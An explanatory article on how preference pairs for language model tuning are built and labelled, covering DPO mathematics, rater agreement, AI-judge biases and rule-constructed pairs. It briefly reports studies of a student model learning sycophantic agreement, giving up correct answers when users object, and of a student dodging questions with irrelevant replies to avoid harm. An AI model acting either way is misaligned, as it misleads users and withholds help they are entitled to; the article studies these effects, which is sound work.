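# Rule-constructed preference pairs compared with human and AI judged preferences

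## What a preference pair is and what a model learns from it

Preference tuning is one of the last stages in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a set of example answers. Preference tuning trains it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. This training pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

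A person can compare the answers and mark the preferred one (a human-judged pair), or a language model or scoring model can do so (an AI-judged pair). In a rule-constructed pair, the preference follows from how the developer produced the answers or from a program's check, without a human or AI judge. All three kinds have the same data fields and work with the same training code, but a model can learn quite different things from them.

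The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with each sentence starting with the letter g. Given the full prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5-Preview wrote a poem that opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow". Given the prompt without the letter requirement, it wrote one that opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Both poems go into the dataset under the full prompt.

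A human rater would probably pick the golden swimmer poem, though one with an ear for verse might forgive the other poem's missing g's. A judge model would get the prompt, both poems and written instructions on what to weigh, and return a verdict. Under a source rule, which goes by where an answer came from, the developer decides before the poem is written that the answer to the full prompt will be the chosen one. That rule would still have marked the golden swimmer poem as chosen if the model had mistakenly begun a sentence with "The". A different kind of rule, a check, goes by what is in the text, and a few lines of code that look at the first letter of every sentence would have caught the mistake.

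### Writing the answers and ordering them

Making a preference pair involves deciding which models write the answers (the generators) and, separately, who or what ranks the answers. Almost any choice of generators can be combined with any choice of ranker.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which people rank two answers from the same model. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues also drew both answers from one model, but had a second model vote 32 times on each pair and used the majority choice. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two of 17 models answered each prompt, and three to five people compared the answers. The open model OLMo 3 learned from two large sets of pairs, which Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive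 Preference Optimization*. In one set, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. In the other, the winning answer always comes from the large model Qwen3-32B and the losing one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

| | A person orders | A judge model orders | A rule orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One generator** | Two samples from one model, compared by raters (Rafailov and colleagues) | Two samples from one model, majority of 32 votes (Banerjee and colleagues) | One model prompted with and without an instruction (Lambert's goldfish) |
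| **Several generators** | Two of 17 models, three to five raters (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs, pool of 23 models (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3's pairs of Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B (Blank and colleagues) |

The word "synthetic" obscures much of this. Lambert uses it both for pairs that a frontier model rated and for the goldfish pair, which no model rated. Comparisons of "human" with "synthetic" data also tend to change both the writer of the answers and the judge. For example, Banerjee and colleagues compare their AI-judged pairs with human datasets that include one drawn from Reddit, so a difference in results has at least two possible causes.

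### From an ordering to a reward

Most preference training rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

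If two responses have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from data. The usual construction takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training then minimises

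$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss takes in which answer won and usually nothing about the margin. Lambert notes that Meta's Llama 2 added a term for how strongly raters preferred the winner, and that Llama 3 dropped it again after the gains shrank.

The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, and it is easy to construct preferences it cannot represent. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three answers, where raters favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with the same probability. To fit these preferences, the three score gaps would have to be equal and add up to zero, so every gap would be zero and the model would predict a 50% chance for each answer in every comparison. A group of raters can produce a cycle like this even if each rater is consistent. *Nash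 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developer sampled. This is relevant to the table above because changing the generator can change the learned reward even if the raters and their preferences stay the same.

### The DPO loss

Until 2023 the usual next step was reinforcement learning. The student, meaning the model in training, wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an optimiser raised the expected score while penalising drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that preference training can work without a separate reward model, and developers soon used their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to train widely used models such as Llama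 3 Instruct.

Their argument starts from the known solution of the penalised problem. For a reward $r$, the best student is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum that nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the student's own probabilities:

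$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how far the student's probability for one answer has moved from the reference's. If the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, the student gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity in the brackets is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$, so $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.5744$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.5744 \approx 0.554$. Before training, when both log-ratios were zero, the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the labels were swapped, the same student would have a loss of about 0.854, and the gradient would point in the opposite direction.

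Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.554, even though the student would have become less likely to write either answer. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, and the rejected answer's falls further. When $\beta$ is small, the two log-ratios can move far apart before the loss corresponds to high confidence in the chosen answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, they have to be about 22 apart for 90 percent confidence.

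Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the chosen answer in each pair. It minimises $-\ln \pi_\theta(y_c|x)$, which trains the student to imitate that answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters with a simple experiment. The student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers gave 6.1, close to the original average. SFT moved the student towards the heading count in its examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two answers, well past the count in either.

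The same contrast appears with ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues filtered a preference dataset to keep only answers written by models weaker than the student. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average benchmark score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

### What a source rule teaches

If DPO trains a model on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, then a rule-constructed dataset teaches the difference between its two sources. When the rule chooses responses by their source, that difference can be stated exactly.

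Fix a prompt. Source C writes every chosen answer and produces text $y$ with probability $p_C(y)$. Source R writes every rejected answer, with probability $p_R(y)$. Now shuffle a pair, hide the labels, and ask how likely it is that $y$, and not the other text $y'$, is the chosen one. Either C wrote $y$ and R wrote $y'$, which has probability $p_C(y)\,p_R(y')$, or C wrote $y'$ and R wrote $y$, which has probability $p_C(y')\,p_R(y)$. Bayes' rule turns these into odds:

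$$\frac{P(y \text{ chosen})}{P(y' \text{ chosen})} = \frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \frac{p_C(y)/p_R(y)}{p_C(y')/p_R(y')}$$

Under Bradley–Terry the logarithm of these odds equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Matching the two sides gives

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

*RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models from verbal feedback, contains this derivation and tests it in a toy setting with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, where the fitted reward matched the formula. The derivation implies that data from a source rule fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even though the model is meant to describe human preferences, which may not fit it.

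The formula gives a high reward to any text that C is more likely to write than R is, regardless of quality. Suppose C uses a bulleted list in 60 percent of its answers and R in 20 percent, and that the two sources are otherwise identical. An answer with a list then gets a reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and one without gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, whether or not lists help anyone. If C is also more accurate, accuracy is rewarded too, and the student learns both, because the labels don't show which difference the developer intended.

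Putting this reward into the formula for the best student gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a student that starts out identical to R, training would end with an exact copy of C. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio goes to the tenth power, so the threefold preference for lists becomes a factor of 59,049 and the student would use a list practically every time. Real training uses low learning rates and stops well short of this optimum, but it heads in the same direction. (The 81 headings are not quite a case of the formula, which has no value for texts that neither source ever writes. There the network extrapolated by itself.)

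Blank and colleagues found evidence that a student can pick up even traits that are absent from the preference data. They tested sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Qwen3-32B does this far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, although OLMo 3's preference data contain no open examples of it. Before preference tuning, the student gave way in about 12 percent of test conversations. It gave way in 35 percent after training on pairs that prefer the large model's answer, and in 0.6 percent after training with the labels reversed. The reversal is persuasive evidence because it changed only the order of the answers in each pair. The derivation alone does not predict this result, since it covers the texts in the dataset and not how a student behaves in conversations unlike them, so the transfer to such conversations is an empirical finding. SFT on the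 chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, as one would expect if most of the signal comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

If a judge scores each text by some criterion and chooses between texts according to the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward is that criterion, whichever model wrote the text. The judge can prefer the smaller model's answer when it is better, whereas a rule that labels pairs by source always marks the larger model's answer as preferred.

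Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put numbers on the contrast. Take a feature that appears in a fraction $a$ of the chosen source's answers and $b$ of the rejected source's. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses ties at random, will identify the chosen answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a - b|$$

For the lists above, that figure is 70 percent, and collecting more pairs from the same two sources does not lower it. If a judge instead picks winners from a varied pool of generators, using a criterion unrelated to lists, the list-heavy model sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the gap averages out and the guess falls to 50 percent.

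The condition in that last step is strong. Stronger models may write longer answers, in which case length correlates with the judge's criterion and keeps predicting the label however large the pool is. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that actual judge models also respond directly to length and formatting. Labels from AI judges and human raters therefore pass on the intended criterion along with any features that accompany it, while labels from a source rule pass on every consistent difference between the sources, relevant or not.

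How much that amounts to depends on how different the sources are. Two models of different sizes differ in many ways. One model wrote both goldfish poems, from prompts that differ by a single instruction, so most of the differences between the poems should come from that instruction. Even so, Lambert remarks that the poem without the constraint was also worse.

### On-policy and off-policy answers

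It also matters whether the student would ever have written the answers in its training data. Answers the student wrote itself are called on-policy, and those from any other source, such as another model or a person, are called off-policy. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that both answers came from the reference model, which is the student before training. When the answers came from a model that was unavailable, they recommended SFT on the chosen answers first, to bring the student closer to the preference data.

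DPO adjusts the probabilities of particular texts, so training on an off-policy pair may do little for the answers the student does produce if it would hardly ever produce either text in the pair. According to Lambert, work around the open model Tülu 3 in late 2024 suggested that at least some answers should come from the student. A year later, OLMo 3 and SmolLM 3 did well with pairs in which Qwen models wrote both answers, and Lambert describes best practice as still evolving. Some variants of DPO instead have the student write new answers throughout training, which requires a way to rank them immediately.

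Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and preference tuning on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that it depended on which answers were preferred.

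A plain source rule cannot use fully on-policy data. If the student writes both answers from the same prompt with the same settings, then $p_C = p_R$, the log-ratio is zero for every text, and the labels are random. A person, a judge model or a program's check can still rank two such answers, but a source rule needs a second source, either another model or a different prompt.

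## How human raters and AI judges produce pairs

A source rule labels a pair before anyone reads it. Having people or models compare the answers takes more steps, and the choices made in those steps affect which answers are labeled as chosen.

### A human pipeline

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* is a set of 40,476 comparisons. The researchers drew prompts from two large collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, and sampled them for a spread of topics, languages and difficulty. In multi-turn conversations, they replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with new ones from the open models in their study to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data. They also removed unsafe prompts and answers, so a model would learn little from the pairs about handling harmful requests.

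Two outside firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 raters. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. Raters could search the web to check facts, but Nvidia barred them from using language models.

Each rater picked one of six verdicts, running from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters could not declare a tie, but they had a seventh option for pairs in which both answers were worthless. The guidelines ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length mostly served as a tie-breaker, and a rater who saw no difference was supposed to lean slightly towards the shorter answer. In one worked example about the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain as the winner but gets the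 date and city wrong ranks above one that names England with the right date and city, because the user asked who won.

Nvidia's team then filtered out any pair for which a rater had called both answers invalid. For the remaining pairs, it scored each verdict from −3 to +3, kept the three closest scores, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. It used their average as the label. The team kept pairs whose average rounded to zero in the public release but left them out of the training data for reward models. Anthropic and Meta have also excluded pairs from training when the rater saw only a slight difference.

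The company managing the raters may also affect their verdicts. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's hedged far more often. Nvidia's researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to be decisive. However, Translated handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier.

### How often raters agree

Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

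$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For graded verdicts like Nvidia's, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Nvidia calculated the high weighted kappa of 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* after filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the kappa at each stage for an earlier Nvidia dataset. The raw verdicts had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the closest three verdicts for each pair and dropping pairs where those three were still widely spread raised it to 0.843. For example, a pair with the verdicts −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed about three in ten pairs. Dropping ties then raised the kappa to 0.878. Picking the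 closest three of five verdicts would raise agreement even among raters who answered at random, so the filtered kappa is weak evidence of how far to trust a single rater.

Other raw figures are no higher. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.389 for preferences derived from the ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Nvidia's paper on those ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024), reports 0.465 for helpfulness at the start and 0.706 after the team and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

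For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, largely by their own intuition. Anthropic checked how well the workers wrote, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers 63 percent of the time, although Banerjee and colleagues cite this much-quoted figure as agreement among annotators. Anthropic had told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

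Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that raters agreed 69.0 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5 percent on which was safer, but only 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. Some of the disagreement in a single label arises because raters weigh helpfulness and safety differently, even when they judge each quality in much the same way.

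If two raters agree on 63 percent of pairs, a rough calculation suggests that about one label in four is wrong. Suppose every pair has one answer that most people would prefer, and each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $q \approx 0.755$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75.5 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. A reward model that fits such labels will learn a gap of that size even for pairs where one answer is plainly better. The majority of three raters would be right 85 percent of the time, which raises the gap to about 1.7.

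Independent rater errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Shared errors, such as a preference for impressive-looking links or for answers that agree with the user, are worse because adding more votes doesn't correct them. Filtering out pairs on which raters disagree doesn't remove shared errors either, and it leaves the student model with little evidence about the questions on which people differ.

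### An AI pipeline

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's. The judge model received a conversation, two replies and a principle from a short written list, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

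Banerjee and colleagues use a similar procedure, but without the list of principles. To make their helpfulness data, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model a random persona and had it write a user's opening message. The same model continued the conversation for up to three turns and then wrote two versions of the final reply. Qwen3-32B voted on each pair 32 times, with the order of the replies shuffled each time because a verdict can depend on which reply comes first. The researchers discarded the 754 of 105,882 pairs that ended in exact ties.

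On average, 91.9 percent of the judge's votes matched the majority for their pair, and 88.1 percent did for pairs of summaries. If the judge had always picked the second reply, shuffling the order would have made its votes random and the average would have been about 57 percent, so order can't have decided most of these pairs. But a consistent judge doesn't necessarily have good judgment, since one that always picked the longer answer would score 100 percent.

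The same paper compares human judgments with those of gpt-oss-20b, the model that graded the finished students. Two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time and with the judge 78 and 66 percent. With only 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by about 12 points. These figures don't measure how well Qwen3-32B, which labelled the training pairs, agrees with people.

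A judge can also score answers one at a time, and the developer then builds pairs from the scores. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 17 open models and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9. It then used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter student on the pairs produced with each judging prompt. The student's benchmark average was 34.0 before DPO. It rose to 43.5 when the judge had scored single answers with a minimal prompt, to 41.5 when the judge had seen two answers together, and to 40.3 with the most elaborate prompt, which included two answers, detailed guidelines and a request for explanations.

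In the same experiments, a single score generated without randomness beat the average of five generated with randomness by 1.9 points. This is slightly at odds with Banerjee and colleagues' use of 32 votes. But repeated votes serve partly to cancel the effect of answer order, which doesn't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time. He and colleagues also tried a specialised reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Llama had scored 84.0 on that test, yet its labels produced a student 1.4 points better.

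### Choosing two answers from many

When a model does the scoring, developers can sample dozens of answers to a prompt and keep only two. They typically sample five, then use the highest-scored answer as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples help in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled up to 200 answers per prompt from each of the four Llama and Mistral models they were training, and scored the answers with a reward model. The trained models did not improve steadily with more samples, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

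To find out why, they treated the scores for each prompt as roughly a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the lowest-scoring answer, the highest-scoring answer, and those nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each student. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. With those pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. That was about 3 points better than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairs whose scores were too close did far worse, with $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$ giving 34.6 percent.

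Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest produced the lowest training loss but not the best student, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. In a bell curve, the lowest of 200 samples falls about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the lowest of five only about 1.2. The worst of 200 may be so bad that the student learns little from telling it apart from the best. Xiao and colleagues instead use the lowest of five random samples as the rejected answer and the highest of all the samples as the chosen one. With these pairs, extra samples did help, up to a point. A study by He and colleagues also found that moderate gaps worked best, at two or three points on a ten-point scale.

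### How well judges match people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models released up to March 2026 in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts, the models matched the experts 79 to 85 percent of the time, leaving out pairs the experts called ties, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. With two equally common outcomes, 85 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70, so the reported kappas presumably include the ties, which the models presumably handle badly. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best judges are much better at identifying a correct answer than at predicting which of two answers an expert will prefer.

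AI judges agree with human raters less often on harder material. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,858 cases in which a user asked two anonymous models for a website and voted for one of the results. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote correctly 65.6 percent of the time from the code alone, and 69.1 percent when it also saw a recording of an agent clicking through both sites. GPT 5.6 Luna did not measurably improve with the recordings. Each vote came from one user, so some of the remaining error is noise that no judge could predict.

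An AI judge can agree with the average human score more closely than individual people do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five assessments per answer. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the mean human score at 0.583, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual workers agreed with the mean of the others at 0.320. This supports replacing a single crowdworker with an AI judge more strongly than it supports replacing a panel.

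AI judges also agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 pairs and found agreement of nearly 80 percent among people and over 90 percent among models. The models may agree more partly because they are more careful and partly because they share habits. A second judge model will mostly repeat the first one's verdicts, including the wrong ones, so a panel of models adds less than its size suggests.

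### Position, length and family

Position bias is a tendency to pick the answer in a particular slot. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick each slot half the time. The table gives their results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Verdicts for the favoured slot | Kappa with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 0.447 |
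| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 0.489 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 0.457 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% | 0.406 |

These differences barely affect the kappas, so a developer who checks only agreement with people could easily miss the bias. Repeating the test doesn't expose it either, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time they judged the same pairs.

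The size of the bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows little bias in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which swapping the order changed its verdict. It picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of these comparisons, and the one shown first both times in only one. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for preference data because two samples from the same student are often close in quality.

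Scoring answers one at a time does not fully avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order of the criteria in a scoring rubric affects judges' scores. Reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer for 15 to 41 percent of prompts, which matters for any recipe that picks its chosen answer from a large batch.

The standard correction for position bias is to shuffle the order of the answers. Suppose a judge would pick the better of two answers 73 percent of the time if position had no effect, which is a reward gap of 1, and that being in the judge's favoured slot adds another 1 to an answer's reward. The judge then picks the better answer 88 percent of the time when it is in the favoured slot and 50 percent when it is in the other, which averages 69 percent over shuffled orders. Shuffling therefore removes the overall bias towards one slot but makes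 the labels slightly noisier, and repeated votes in both orders make up most of that loss.

Length bias in AI judges seems to have shrunk. Work from 2023 found large effects, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Their result comes from one benchmark and one judging prompt, and a correlation near zero could also arise if a judge favors long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. It is therefore too early to drop the length corrections that benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 apply.

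A third bias, known as preference leakage, arises when the judge is related to a generator and favours its answers. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other's output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. The bias can also affect tests. GPT-4 decided which answers count as correct for part of RewardBench, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. When one model writes both answers, as in Banerjee and colleagues' data, the judge cannot favour a related model within the pair. When the answers come from a pool of generators, the judge may well be related to one of them, and shuffling the order of the answers does not remove the resulting bias.

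Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that more comparisons can't remove a systematic bias and that the statistical model has to include it. *OSCAR* (2026) does this by extending Bradley–Terry. In outline, the probability that judge $j$ picks the first answer becomes

$$\sigma\big(s_j\,(r_1 - r_2) + p_j + \ell_j\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + f_j\,\Delta_{\text{family}}\big)$$

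where $s_j$ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and the other three coefficients measure its response to position, to length and to answers from its own family. Adding the position term improved predictions on four datasets. The method's purpose is ranking models on leaderboards, where each model has many comparisons to average over. Someone labelling single pairs has simpler options, such as choosing a judge unrelated to any of the generators.

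### Reddit votes as labels

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) falls between a human-judged and a rule-constructed set. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums where people ask questions, on subjects from baking to law. Of two comments on the same post, SHP counts one as preferred if it was posted later but has the higher score. Earlier comments get more views and therefore more votes, so a later comment's higher score is better evidence of quality. (One line in the dataset's description reverses the order, but the explanation and the data fields both show the preferred comment coming later.) The post needs a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2.

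People voted without having to compare the two comments, and a program used the votes to rank them. Reddit users can see the current score when they vote, and a high score attracts more votes. Stanford warns that the chosen comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. The rule also means that the chosen comment is always the later one, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to favor signs that a comment was written later, such as a response to what others have said.

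Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models on SHP, first with SFT on the winning comments and then with DPO. All three scored below their untrained baselines on helpfulness, while results from training on Nvidia's human comparisons improved steadily as the budget grew. The researchers suggest three causes. Reddit scores reflect humour, visibility and a forum's customs as well as helpfulness. The comments are forum posts, so SFT moves the student away from the assistant style that scores well in the evaluation. Students trained on SHP also varied more in answer length than those trained on any other data source, which suggests that SHP gives them inconsistent examples to imitate.

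They also cleaned the data, keeping only one pair per post from four well-structured forums, and only pairs in which the winner had more than twice the loser's score. This didn't close the gap, so they conclude that the preference signal is probably at fault. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the cleaned data still consisted of forum comments, and SFT on those would still have changed the student's style. The votes aren't random, since Stanford reports that a fairly small model can learn to predict the winner 72 to 73 percent of the time.

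### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't easily find out how the largest developers divide the work between people and judge models, and Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. Nvidia's researchers pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest judge models available. The researchers took this as a sign that expert labels remain valuable. Open models such as OLMo 3 are better documented, and Meta has described how it collected human comparisons for Llama 3. Licensing can also affect the choice between human and AI judges, because OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 has labelled. Nvidia could release its human-judged pairs for almost any purpose.

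## Pairs built from opposite instructions

One model wrote the goldfish poems under two different prompts. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had already built whole datasets this way in *RLCD*. They gave a model the same conversation twice, adding a short description of a good answer the first time and of a bad answer the second. They labelled the first response as chosen and the second as rejected, without anyone reading them. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

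Two matching prompts might differ only in the words in brackets after the assistant's name, such as "harmless response" and "harmful response". For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs of descriptions to match the 16 instructions given to the judge model in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted the positive prompt to be more likely than the negative one to produce the trait the developer wants. They also wanted the prompts to be otherwise as similar as possible, so that the answers would differ little in other ways.

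The researchers found that the second criterion often deserved more attention, because the model responded strongly to small hints. When descriptions mentioned politeness, the student soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. When the descriptions covered only harmlessness, the student often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful.

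### Cleaner labels and easier examples

In one example, a user who has just asked how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about a person. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, went along with this. The same model, as judge, gave one of them a 58 percent chance of being the better reply, which was further from 50 percent than its score on most pairs. Under the opposite prompts, one reply began "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and the other "By all means, please do".

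A judge that can't tell two answers apart produces many wrong labels, and these cancel out right ones. If 55 of 100 labels are right, the 45 wrong ones leave a net of 10 teaching the student the right preference. If 90 are right, the net is 80. Opposite prompts make the labels more accurate, but they also make the examples easier. Telling a warning from enthusiastic encouragement teaches a student little about difficult cases, while two similar answers with a correct label would show it more precisely what makes one answer better. Yang and colleagues accepted this trade-off, which is worthwhile only while the available judge is poor.

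*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that once two answers differ enough, making the rejected one even worse adds little, and that improving the chosen one helps training more.

To compare their pairs with AI-judged ones, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on each kind. They generated the data once with LLaMA-7B and once with the larger LLaMA-30B. For the AI-judged pairs, the same model wrote and judged the answers. Human raters then compared 200 pairs of replies per task from the trained models. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

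| Human scores, opposite prompts against AI-judged pairs | 7B model made the data | 30B model made the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 |

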